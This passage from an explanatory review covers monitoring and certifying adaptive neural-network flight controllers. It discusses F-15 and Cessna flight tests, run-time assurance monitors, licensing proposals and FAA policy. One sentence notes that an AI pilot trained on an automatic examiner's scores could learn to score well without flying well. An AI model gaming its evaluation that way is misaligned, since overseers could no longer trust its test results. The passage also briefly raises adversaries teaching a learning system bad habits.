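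Those averages rest on very few ratings. The average of 4 matches the mean of the 5, 3 and 4 in the earlier table, which includes pilot A's first, unpractised flight. Without that flight, the average would be 3.5, and the apparent gain from Gen2a would be half a point instead of one point. The average of 5 matches the mean of pilot A's 3 and pilot B's 7 for roll. Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data.

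The measured errors are better evidence that the redesign worked, though the pilots could not repeat their stick movements exactly. The team also tested Gen2a on the type of failure that had exposed the earlier faults. Its success suggests that the redesign probably fixed those faults, but is weaker evidence of how the controller would handle untested damage.

### Later flights

In 2013, NASA tested an adaptive controller for its large rocket, the Space Launch System, on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's motion. The aircraft flew more than 100 trajectories. Like the MH-96, this controller has no neural network. It adds adaptation to a fixed controller, strengthening the response when the tracking error is too large and weakening it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA says the design has a direct connection to classical stability margins, a connection that the F-15's learning rule lacked.

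The Cessna Citation flights of November 2022 and August 2023 tested the reinforcement-learning controller described in the section on simulation. This controller also has no neural network, but it had to learn much more. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes 21 trials in which the controller began with no information about how the aircraft would respond. After each trial, the team erased what the controller had learned.

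In each of the first ten trials, the controller moved a control surface in a set pattern for about 20 seconds to learn how the aircraft responded, trained itself to follow commands, and then froze what it had learned for the final test. Five of these trials missed the specification. In two of those five, the controller had learned the wrong sign for the elevator's effect, so it moved the elevator the wrong way. In the simple model from earlier sections, each step multiplies the error by (1 − bg), where b is the effect of the control surfaces and g is the gain. With a gain of 1, the error doubles at every step if b is −1 instead of +1.

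The other three misses were in roll, where the aircraft drifted away from level flight before the controller had learned enough. The controller kept learning throughout the remaining 11 trials, all of which met the specification. Konatala and colleagues suggest that continued learning let it compensate for its earlier mistakes. This complicates certification, because freezing a controller makes it easier to verify but may lock in a mistake. However, the team was changing its procedures during the tests, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Eleven successes are also too few to show high reliability, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

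To test adaptation, the team flew the aircraft twice in its normal configuration and once each with the landing gear down, the flaps at 15 degrees and the flaps at 40 degrees. The controller followed roll commands in every configuration, though it oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. Its learned control policy parameters differed more between the first normal flight and the 40-degree flight than between the two normal flights, as one would expect if it had adapted. But the team flew each changed configuration only once, so ordinary variation between flights could account for some of the difference.

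The pilots changed the configuration before switching the controller on, so it never had to handle a change while learning. It also followed automatic commands, not a pilot's, and controlled only pitch or only roll in each trial. Even in the successful trials, it spent 20 to 25 seconds learning before it took control. Another system would have to keep a badly damaged aircraft flying during that time.

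### What a few pilots can establish

A few flights can reveal a fault. Pilot B's two ratings of 7 gave the team good reason to look for a problem in roll, and the recorded weights helped it find a likely cause. Showing that a controller helps pilots in general requires many more pilots. If the networks made no difference and each pilot was equally likely to prefer them on or off, there would be a 25 per cent chance that two pilots would both prefer them on, but only about a 3 per cent chance that five pilots would all do so.

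More flights by the same two pilots would give better estimates of those pilots' reactions, but not of how much pilots differ. For a fairer test, the team could recruit pilots who had never flown with the failure and randomly assign half to fly with the networks on, without telling any of them which group they were in. The team would compare the pilots' first attempts, so that practice could not favour either group. It could repeat the flights afterwards to measure how the pilots and the networks adapted to each other, but it would have to analyse those results separately.

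## Monitoring and limiting the network in operation

The F-15 team could fly neural networks whose learning nobody had proved stable because it designed the rest of the control system on the assumption that the networks would sometimes be wrong. Engineers who follow this strategy verify a simpler set of limits and monitors around the learning component, rather than the component itself. These limits and monitors can reduce the component's effect on the aircraft or switch it off.

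### How the F-15 contained its networks

The aircraft's four Level A flight control computers duplicated one another, but the networks ran on a single Level B processor. Larson and colleagues explain that using one processor kept the hardware and software simple but added risk, because no second copy could take over. Burken and Larson therefore assumed that the processor's signals might "go hard over" at any time, meaning that a faulty command would move a control surface rapidly in one direction and keep it there. A computer fault, a coding error or bad learning could each cause a hardover, and the team did not have to predict which would.

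The pilots required that switching the networks off never change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g from steady flight, or the sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The team also limited the load on the structure to 80 per cent of the design limit, to leave room for errors in its loads model and the adaptive controller.

The team's first monitor switched the networks off when a measurement such as acceleration or angle of attack left a set range. In a simulated nose-up hardover, it switched them off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not switch them off at all. The team judged both responses unacceptable.

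The solution was a floating limiter, which checks the networks' commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It keeps a window of permitted values around each command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can follow. The window re-centres on the command only slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command to the window's speed, signals the network to stop learning, and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the flight computers switch the networks off. They also do so if a command leaves a wider, fixed range.

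For pitch, the window setting was 52 degrees per second squared and the timer ran for a tenth of a second. With a stabilator locked at trim, the window could eventually move by 90 degrees per second squared every second. Assume that 52 is the distance from the window's centre to its edge. If a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 290, just inside the fixed range of 300, the flight computers receive 52 at first and 61 a tenth of a second later, when the networks switch off.

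Larson and colleagues simulated hardovers after two of the failures they planned to fly:

| Simulated failure | Limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak load on the forward fuselage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% of design limit |
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | On | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator locked at trim | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% of design limit |
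| Left stabilator locked at trim | On | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

The vertical figures include the 1 g of steady flight, so a peak of 2.5 g is a change of 1.5 g, which is within the pilots' limit. The team repeated such tests with the hardover starting at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The main attraction of the strategy is that the team could insert the worst command directly and did not need to sample learning histories.

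Burken and Larson also describe a loads monitor, which modelled the loads at 40 points on the aircraft's structure and disengaged the networks if any load exceeded its design limit. The flight computers then returned gradually to conventional control over one second, because an abrupt change could jolt the aircraft.

The floating limiter relied on information that an airliner would not have. Its settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which were available to the flight computers because they had inserted the failure themselves. Before a failure, the pitch window moved by only 1 degree per second squared every second. With a stabilator locked at trim, this rate rose to 50 during a three-second transition and 90 after that. With the other stabilator failures, it was 60 throughout. If real damage occurred without warning and the network correctly jumped to a command of 60, the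 window's edge would stay at about 52 under the pre-failure setting, and the limiter would trip. Under the fastest setting, 90, the edge would reach 60 just before the timer ran out. A production aircraft would need either a way to detect the damage or a single compromise setting.

A slow error can also get past the limiter, because the window moves with any command that changes slowly enough. When an engineering pilot flew the redesigned controller in a simulator with no failure, four of the yaw network's weights kept growing throughout each test, and so did its command. The weights stayed small and switching the network off caused little disturbance, but on a longer flight the team would have had to rely on the fixed limits to stop the growth.

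In some simulations of the largest failures, the limiter tripped within a few time steps after the networks were engaged. The team reran these cases with stick movements recorded from a human pilot, who could compensate for the aircraft's behaviour. The floating limiter then tripped 14 times during the project. Burken and Larson do not separate real faults from false alarms or give the number of engagements, so we can't calculate an error rate from these trips. Even a false alarm takes away the network's help, possibly when the pilot needs it.

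### Detecting unfamiliar data

Researchers at West Virginia University looked for earlier signs of trouble in the data that a network learns from. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, uses support vector data description, which draws a boundary around normal data and flags anything outside it as novel. The method needs no examples of failures, so it suits a controller meant to handle damage that nobody has listed in advance.

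In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal data. If normal readings run from 2 to 6, the centre is 4 and the radius is 2, so a reading of 7 is novel. But if the normal readings are all close to 2 or 6, the sphere wrongly accepts a reading of 4. To let the boundary follow the data more closely, the researchers measured similarity by

K(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/s²)

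which is 1 for identical readings and close to 0 for very different ones. With just two normal readings, 2 and 6, the squared distance of a new reading z from the centre becomes

D² = 1.5 + K(2, 6)/2 − K(z, 2) − K(z, 6)

If s = 1, D² is 0.5 for the normal readings and 1.46 for a reading of 4, so the method flags 4 as novel. If s = 4, D² is 0.32 for the normal readings but only 0.13 for 4, so the method accepts it. The engineer's choice of s therefore partly determines which readings count as abnormal.

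Liu and colleagues tested the detector on a simulator of the earlier F-15 system, in which a network learned the errors in stored aerodynamic values. They drew the boundary from 800 data points recorded during 40 seconds of normal flight. They then simulated a stabilator stuck at 3 degrees and, separately, the loss of half an aileron. The novelty measure reached its highest values after each failure, and was higher for the aileron, the more serious of the two. Finding the boundary originally took a number of steps proportional to n³ for n data points. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced this to n^(3/2) log n by dividing the data into parts and combining the results, which made the detector fast enough for real-time use.

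Forty seconds of flight leaves out most normal manoeuvres, so a detector trained only on that might flag the first steep turn. A more basic difficulty is that after real damage the network has to learn from unfamiliar data, so blocking them would defeat its purpose. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, dealt with this by considering how far outside the boundary the data go and how long they stay there. Their filter blocks data from brief disturbances but lets data from lasting failures through to the network. Telling the two apart takes time, which delays learning. If a filter on the second-generation F-15 controller waited half a second to do so, the network would miss 40 learning steps just after the failure.

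### Judging whether the learning has worked

Liu and colleagues also monitored the learning itself with four quantities that resemble Lyapunov functions. These quantities measure how far the network's internal representation is from the data, so they should fall towards zero as the network learns. In the simulator, they spiked when the stabilator jammed, then approached zero within about 50 data points, or two and a half seconds. They took longer after the aileron damage.

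Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, derived a way to use the size of a disturbance to predict how many learning cycles the network will need to become stable again. In the one-weight network that halves its error at each step, for example, an error of 8 falls to 0.25 in five steps. A monitor could use such a prediction to set a deadline. If the network is predicted to settle in two seconds and has not settled after four, there is good reason to switch it off.

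A network's weights can settle while the aircraft is still unsafe to fly. When pilot B's F-15 oscillated in roll, a dead zone was keeping one of the important roll weights nearly constant. A monitor that checked only whether that weight had settled would have missed the problem.

These stability monitors suit a network that learns from every measurement as it arrives. For networks that learn from measurements in batches, Liu developed a validity index, which uses statistics gathered during learning to rate how trustworthy each output is. In experiments with the F-15 system, the index identified regions where the network fitted poorly because it had too little data or had not learned enough. Two identical outputs can deserve very different amounts of trust if they are based on different amounts of data. For the same spread of measurements, an average of 3 measurements has ten times the standard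 error of an average of 300.

Gupta and colleagues developed a Bayesian confidence tool that estimates a probability distribution for the network's weights and uses it to calculate a confidence interval for the output. For example, if a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its input is 2, the output has a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.4.

This method could help with Jacklin's two accelerometers, where the data show only that the two weights add up to 1. While both sensors read 2, the interval has zero width. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output becomes twice the first weight. If that weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval widens to about ±2.

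In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, the interval was narrow at first, widened substantially after a canard failure, and narrowed again as the pilot moved the stick and the network learned. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) presents a test with a 2-degree stabilator failure in which confidence was high when control errors were small. These results are encouraging, but the interval's accuracy depends on the statistical model used to compute it. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

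### The missing error rates

Liu et al. and Gupta et al. both present their simulator results as graphs, without detection or false-alarm rates. Detecting two failures out of two is weak evidence, because a detector that caught only 22 per cent of failures would still catch both about 5 per cent of the time.

False alarms matter at least as much because a monitor makes so many checks. A monitor that checked the data 20 times a second and wrongly raised an alarm on one check in 10,000 would give a false alarm about every eight minutes. If a real failure occurred once in 10,000 flight hours, there would be 72,000 false alarms for each real failure.

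Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the rate to one false alarm in about 58 days of flying if the checks were independent. The checks are not independent, because a gust that disturbs one measurement will usually disturb the next one a twentieth of a second later. Engineers would therefore have to measure the real rate over many hours of varied normal flight. This is easier than measuring how well the monitor detects damage, because data from normal flight is plentiful.

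### Run-time assurance

Engineers call the general arrangement run-time assurance. *GURU* traces it to the Simplex architecture, described in 2001, in which a decision module switches control from a high-performance component to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the edge of safe operation. Engineers have since used the idea in flight control and, in work from 2024 and 2025, in autonomous spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback component only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and need not do everything the high-performance component does.

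The current aviation standard for this method is ASTM International's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though it may also apply to parts of crewed ones, and one appendix covers adaptive flight control with a neural network. The standard describes an unverified "complex function" surrounded by verified parts. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when necessary. The developer must verify these parts to the level that a safety assessment requires.

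The standard distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and is descending at 100 feet per second. If detection and switching take half a second, it loses 50 feet before the recovery begins. If the recovery slows the descent by 25 feet per second every second, the aircraft loses another 200 feet before it levels off, so the threshold must be at least 1,250 feet. ASTM requires developers to account for all such delays. It also advises them to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. It advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

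A recent flight test avoided abrupt switching altogether. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that supervised a human pilot in the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, during five flights in September 2024. The system continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It takes h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, and combines the two commands as

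command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive number that engineers choose. If h is in feet and β is 0.01, the backup supplies about 5 per cent of the command at a margin of 300 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual change and keeps some control until the margin runs out.

The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits on acceleration, altitude or position. In the model, limiting the commanded acceleration was enough to prevent any overshoot, but in flight the measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. The model also left out wind. The tests are good evidence that run-time assurance can work on a fast, undamaged aircraft, but damage could invalidate both the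 model and the backup manoeuvre.

### When the fallback cannot fly the aircraft

The main objection to run-time assurance is that switching to a fallback is safe only if the fallback can fly the aircraft, and learning is most valuable when the fallback cannot. In the altitude example, suppose damage halves the rate at which the recovery slows the descent, to 12.5 feet per second every second. The recovery then takes 400 feet instead of 200, so an aircraft that begins it on time descends 200 feet below the limit.

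ASTM acknowledges the problem by defining a system's "coverage" as only the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Developers must use the system only within that coverage. They can extend it by adding recovery functions for particular kinds of damage, but this again requires a list of the kinds of damage to cover.

The simple model from earlier sections can be extended to show what the fallback and the limits can do. Each step now multiplies the error by a − bg instead of 1 − bg, where a is the factor by which the error would change without any control. As before, b is the effect of the control surfaces and g is the gain. The error dies away only if a − bg is between −1 and 1. The values below are invented.

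| Aircraft | Conventional gain, 0.8 | Learned gain with a limit of 1.8 | Learned gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3 |
| Moderate damage (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Severe damage (a = 1.5, b = 0.2) | 1.34 | 1.14 | 0.7 |

After moderate damage, switching to the conventional controller makes the error grow by 10 per cent at every step. A monitor that switched the network off when it reached its limit would therefore cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

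One option is to limit the network's authority without switching it off. If the gain is kept between 0 and 1.8, the healthy aircraft stays stable whatever the network learns, and the network can still correct enough for moderate damage. It can't correct enough for severe damage, which needs a gain that would make a healthy aircraft violently unstable. Designers could raise the limit after a failure, much as the F-15's limiter widened its tolerance, but the system would first have to detect the failure reliably.

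Another reply is to leave learning off until the aircraft needs it, which Jacklin recommends as one way to stop sensor noise from corrupting what a system has learned. This also changes the balance of risks. Suppose one flight in a million suffers damage that the conventional controller cannot handle, and learning raises the chance of survival from 20 to 60 per cent. Over a million flights, learning saves an average of 0.4 aircraft. Suppose a detector also mistakenly turns learning on during 100 healthy flights, and the network makes one of those aircraft unflyable. Without a fallback, the network causes more losses than it prevents. A fallback that works 99 times in 100 reduces the expected loss from mistaken activation to 0.01 aircraft.

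The fallback can therefore be worth having even if it is useless after severe damage, because it protects healthy aircraft from the network, and this answers much of the objection. But the benefit disappears if the monitor also switches the network off after real damage, and the early trips in the F-15 simulations occurred with the largest failures. Keeping learning off also makes the aircraft depend on the detector. If the detector misses the damage, the network never helps, and if it responds late, the network starts learning from a larger error.

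Designers can also freeze the weights once the errors are small, which stops later noise or unusual manoeuvres from spoiling working weights. The frozen weights could serve as a new fallback, better suited to the damaged aircraft than the original controller. However, the weights can be wrong even when the errors are small, so freezing may lock in a mistake, as it seems to have done in some of the Cessna Citation trials.

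The frozen weights may also stop working when the aircraft slows to land. The force from a control surface varies roughly with the square of speed, so flying 30 per cent slower about halves b. In the severely damaged aircraft, a gain of 4 multiplies the error by 0.7 at each step when b is 0.2, but by 1.1 when b is 0.1, so the error grows. The network would then have to resume learning during the approach, close to the ground, where the pilot has the least time to recover from a wrong correction.

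## The comparison with human pilots and proposals to license learning systems

A human pilot is usually the last safeguard behind a learning controller, but pilots have not been verified either. They keep learning throughout their careers, and no authority can predict exactly what one will do in an emergency. Authorities still approve them, through training, examinations, supervised flying and regular rechecks. Several engineers have proposed approving learning machines in much the same way. This would avoid the need to predict what a machine will learn, but it works only if a network resembles a pilot in the relevant ways.

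### How far the likeness goes

Two pilots who leave flight school with the same marks will fly differently after a year on different routes, just as two copies of a network will behave differently after different flights. Pilots and networks can both pick up bad habits, and a network can even learn them from a pilot, as the F-15's network may have done when its pilots began moving the stick diagonally. Nobody can test either in every situation beforehand.

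Most of the differences make the network easier to examine:

| | Human pilot | Online learning network |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each pilot has to train separately | An engineer can copy the weights exactly |
| Recording | Pilots remember only part of what they learned from | A computer can log the whole learning history and replay it |
| Resetting | A pilot can't drop a habit on request | An engineer can restore earlier weights |
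| Inspection | Nobody can read a skill from a pilot's brain | Anyone can print the weights, though those of a large network are hard to interpret |

A human pilot's advantage over a learning network is general competence. An examiner who sees an applicant land well at two airports can expect a decent landing at a third, and can expect the applicant to avoid a truck on the runway even if none appeared during the test, because the applicant had years of practice at seeing and avoiding things before the first flying lesson. The F-15's pitch network had seven weights, and its good performance on one manoeuvre is weak evidence of how it will perform on another that combines its inputs differently.

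### The check-ride argument

In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, the chair of an industry committee on certifying AI in aviation, suggests that certifiers assess neural networks much as examiners assess human pilots. He notes that examiners do not measure a pilot's neural activity and would not know how to interpret it if they did. They rely on ground school, flight school and the check ride, a test flight with the pilot. For a neural network, the equivalent of judging a ground school is checking whether the training data represent the real world, and the equivalent of designing a check ride is choosing the simulators and test procedures.

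Both of Roboff's questions concern what a network has learned before its check ride, so they suit a frozen network better than one that keeps learning. The comparison with neurons also fits large networks better than small ones. The F-15's designers could explain what each of the 23 weights did, so an examiner who ignored the weights would miss useful evidence.

### Authority that grows in stages

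The most detailed proposal is *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that advises the Department of Defense. The paper defines a licence as permission to carry out certain missions in certain conditions. Like a driver's licence, such a licence reflects enough assurance for the purpose, not proof beyond all doubt that the holder is safe.

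Each licence is based on a set of "dependability cases". A case consists of a claim, such as "the system will not crash into obstacles", the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The evidence can include proofs about the design, test results, earlier certifications of related claims, and the system's record in similar conditions. Testers also compare the system's behaviour with an independent standard, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The standard can identify failures without having to specify the best action. For example, it is easy to tell that a vehicle has got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a path may be difficult. For a damaged F-15, the reference model could supply part of such a standard.

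The system then gains authority in stages, with experience under each licence used as evidence for granting the next. In one example, a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights is first licensed for light winds over flat ground. Intermediate licences cover either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both, and the final licence covers general operations.

For a system that learns, the developer has to repeat the tests at intervals, after particular events, or both. The new licence may be wider or narrower than the old one, and if it is narrower, engineers may be able to reset the system to the state it was in when it entered service. A monitor that finds the system departing further from the standard could trigger a "recall" of that unit. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues give another reason for rechecking, which is that an adversary could teach a system bad habits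 when little is at stake, then exploit them when a lot is. This reason has no close parallel in ordinary pilot licensing.

Graded authority would limit the harm from early mistakes, but experience in easy conditions may be poor evidence of how a system will perform in hard ones. Fortune (2015) reports this objection to learner's permits for self-driving cars, since practice in good conditions does not improve their performance in rough ones, though it notes that machine learning could change that. The problem is worse for a controller meant for damaged aircraft, which could fly for years without encountering real damage, and its dead zones might prevent it from learning anything in that time. Hours flown with earlier weights are also weaker evidence of how the controller will perform with its current ones.

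London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer a process modeled on the approval of new drugs. Developers would first look for failure points in simulation and controlled settings, then test in the real world under close monitoring, starting with easy conditions, and finally measure reliability over a longer period. London and Danks give little weight to a claim such as two million miles without an accident unless the developer says where and in what conditions the vehicle drove. Their stages resemble those of Tate and colleagues. However, a drug keeps the same composition after approval, so the comparison suits a frozen network better than one that keeps learning.

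### A helicopter takes the test

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) examines how the US Navy might replace a pilot's judgement. Navy engineers certify that an aircraft is safe when flown by a qualified pilot. The pilot's commanding officer decides who is qualified, largely on the basis of trust. A helicopter commander needs at least 500 flight hours and must face an oral board of senior officers, typically for two hours. One squadron's commander asked candidates a question with no right answer, about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery.

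Costello then analysed test flights of a UH-1 helicopter that used laser sensors to choose its own landing sites. Over six flights in controlled conditions, the helicopter made 33 landings that met the requirements, and Costello judged that it would have passed this stage. It then made 46 autonomous landings over 15 flights during a Marine Corps exercise in the California desert. There it rejected some usable sites because it counted shrubs as obstacles. When marines marked a landing site with sandbags, it treated them as an obstruction and chose another spot.

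None of these landing decisions was unsafe, but the senior officers who qualify human pilots all agreed that the system did not meet their standard. They wanted to see judgement in situations nobody had planned for.

More worryingly, on two of the six controlled flights the safety pilot had to take over near the start of a flight segment because the helicopter was heading towards trees. The record for those two flights still shows 13 landings and no aborted ones, because the test was about landing. The lasers had detected obstacles quickly, but the software needed seconds to add them to its map and plan a way round. Engineers responded by making the helicopter wait longer before departing. A human examiner would be unlikely to think of testing whether an applicant needs several seconds to react to a tree straight ahead.

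The helicopter followed fixed programming and did not learn in flight. Its results are therefore evidence about giving a pilot's test to a machine, but not about how long a pass would stay valid for a machine that learns.

### A flight school with an automatic examiner

Researchers at ILS, University of Stuttgart, are building a flight school for AI pilots in a commercial flight simulator. *Trusting AI Pilots?* describes an electronic instructor that demonstrates manoeuvres and emergency procedures for the AI to imitate, and an electronic examiner that scores the result. The researchers automated both jobs because they expect an AI to need far more practice than a person.

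The examiner's scores include safety, control handling and progress towards the mission's goals. It tracks the average error from a target and how much that error varies. Both figures are necessary. An aircraft that holds 3,050 feet instead of 3,000 has an average error of 50 feet and no variation. One that swings evenly between 2,900 and 3,100 feet has an average error of zero but gives a much worse ride.

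The group reports no results so far and leaves open whether its method could lead to a licence. The design also uses the examiner's scores as training feedback, so an AI could learn to score well without becoming equally good at flying. A fair final exam would need scenarios and scoring rules that were not used in training.

### One copy or the whole fleet

A human pilot's licence applies to one person. One examination of a frozen network can cover every identical copy on the same type of aircraft, although any fault the examiner misses will also be in every copy. Copies of an online learning network start identical but diverge as they learn, so an examination of one becomes less informative about the others over time.

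Tate and colleagues write of recalling a "unit", which suggests that each machine would be licensed individually. A workable arrangement might combine a general approval of the learning rule, starting weights and limits with a separate licence for each aircraft's current weights. If 500 aircraft each needed a two-hour check flight every month, the checks would take 12,000 flight hours a year. Engineers could avoid most of those flights by copying each aircraft's weights into a simulator overnight and running hundreds of tests, but they would then be relying on the simulator's model.

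Examining a copy also leaves the original network unchanged, whereas it would otherwise learn from the exam. Engineers can delete the copy afterwards. They should test it both with learning switched off, to measure its present skill, and with learning on.

### How much learning voids a licence

London and Danks propose that regulators re-evaluate a vehicle after any change to its hardware, its software or the conditions in which it operates. If a change in weights counts as a change in software, the F-15's networks could need a new approval 80 times a second. Luuk van Dijk of Daedalean avoids the question by freezing his company's networks. He says of a network that keeps learning in flight, "I have no idea how to prove anything about it anymore" (Vertical, *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*).

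Tate and colleagues expect a licence to limit how much a system may learn and where it may apply what it has learned, but they do not say how to measure the amount. The distance the weights have moved is a poor measure. In the simple controller from earlier sections, which multiplies the error by 1 − g at each step, raising the gain g from 0.5 to 1.5 leaves the error shrinking just as fast. Raising it from 1.9 to 2.1, a fifth of that distance, makes the error grow. It would be better to rerun a fixed set of scenarios and withdraw the licence if any response fell outside its limits.

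Periodic checks are harder to rely on for learning systems than for pilots, because learning systems can change much faster. Pilots' skills change slowly enough for such checks to make sense. The Navy recertifies the automatic landing system on its aircraft carriers every 24 months, but Costello describes nothing in that system that learns. The one-weight controller with slow actuators drifted into instability in six minutes, so it could pass a check before take-off and be dangerous soon afterwards. If a controller's licence lapses in mid-air, a badly damaged aircraft may have no other controller that can fly it.

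Pilots keep their licences while they learn on the job because long experience has shown that they mostly improve with practice. A proponent of licensing learning systems could cite this as a precedent, but nobody has comparable experience with online learning networks, and in laboratory experiments continued training has often made networks worse.

### What a human's exam leaves out

London and Danks point out that driving tests rely on the assumption that a person who knows the rules and can drive a simple course can also cope on real roads. That assumption may be reasonable for people but not for machines. Suppose 80 of every 100 human applicants would cope with an emergency that the exam leaves out, and all 80 pass. Only two of the other 20 pass, because people who would mishandle the emergency usually do badly in the exam too. About 98 per cent of those who pass (80 of 82) would then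 cope. In a machine, the ability to pass the exam may be unrelated to the ability to handle the emergency. If 80 of every 100 machines would cope, and half of those pass along with half of the other 20, then 80 per cent of the machines that pass (40 of 50) would cope, the same share as before the exam.

Robotaxis have already failed in ways that driving tests do not cover. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes a Cruise car in San Francisco that ran over a pedestrian in 2023 after another driver had knocked her into its path. The software did not detect her under the car, which dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Eight months later, a Waymo car caught on a metal barrier and kept going, scraping five parked vehicles. Examiners do not test whether a driver will stop in such cases, because they assume that a person would.

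Comparisons of overall accident rates are also inconclusive. Bauranov reports two deaths in Waymo's first 200 million miles, a rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, against 1.1 for all US traffic. With only two deaths, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6. Bauranov also warns that such comparisons can hide failures peculiar to machines. In aviation, even the choice of human benchmark is unclear, because pilots vary widely in ability, as Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* points out.

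Few proponents of licensing want to rely on an exam alone. The Stuttgart group would add its tests to existing software assurance, and Tate and colleagues also call for proofs and for monitoring in operation. This makes licensing much more defensible, but most of the assurance still comes from the same kinds of evidence as before, with the same weaknesses. Licensing adds a way to match a machine's authority to that evidence and to withdraw that authority later. Tate and colleagues themselves concluded in 2016 that existing methods were not yet good enough for fielding systems that learn.

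Another defence of licensing is that familiar routines such as driving exams may build public trust better than technical checklists, as Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*. They may be right, but if passing the exam does not predict safe behaviour, its familiarity would make people trust the machine more than they should.

### Data that could show whether licensing works

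To find out whether an exam predicts safety, researchers would have to follow machines that failed it as well as machines that passed. Regulators could not allow the failed machines into service, but researchers could test them in a simulator. They could give many copies of a network different learning histories, give every copy the exam, and then put them all through emergencies that appeared in neither the training nor the exam. If 5 per cent of those that passed and 20 per cent of those that failed then lost control, about 75 networks in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

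Rechecks need a separate trial. If 300 aircraft each learned for a year and all then passed a recheck, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar aircraft would fail. The operators would also have to record every dangerous event between checks, because rechecks are of little use against trouble that starts and ends between them. None of the licensing proposals described here comes with recheck results or records of dangerous events.

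Human licensing improved partly because investigators traced accidents to gaps in training. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, authorities made airline pilots around the world train for stalls at high altitude. Bauranov wants regulators to make robotaxi companies learn from one another's failures in the same way, and points out that their vehicles already record detailed logs that investigators can replay. An online learning network's logs would have to include its weights and learning history, or investigators could not tell whether other aircraft were learning the same mistake.

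## What regulators permit

Licences for machines that keep learning in service are still only proposals. Aviation authorities have been developing a simpler approach, in which a network must stop learning before it enters service and engineers must check any later version before it flies. US medical regulators allow more change after approval if the manufacturer has described it beforehand, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea.

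### Learned and learning systems in the United States

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides AI systems into "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, like a frozen network, and "learning AI", which keeps changing, as the F-15's networks did. The FAA avoided "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think "online" meant connected to the internet.

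The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they require results rather than particular methods. A system must perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. But developers lack an accepted way to show this, since nobody can trace thousands of weights back to written requirements. Developers may retrain a network on data recorded in service, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often they can issue updates.

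That approach can't work for learning AI, because nobody could assess every version as it appeared. The FAA concludes that the assurance has to cover the learning itself, and that developers must build it into either the operating environment or the learning process. The F-15's floating limiter resembles the first option, and a learning rule that accepted only changes already proved safe would be an example of the second. The FAA adds that such systems may need new regulations, perhaps requiring active monitoring or "recurrent certification".

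Recurrent certification sounds like the regular rechecks in the licensing proposals, but the FAA rejects the comparison with human pilots. One of its principles is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, because calling it a "copilot" blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong. The FAA holds the designer responsible unless the law provides otherwise. A regulator could still require repeated checks without treating the machine as a licence holder.

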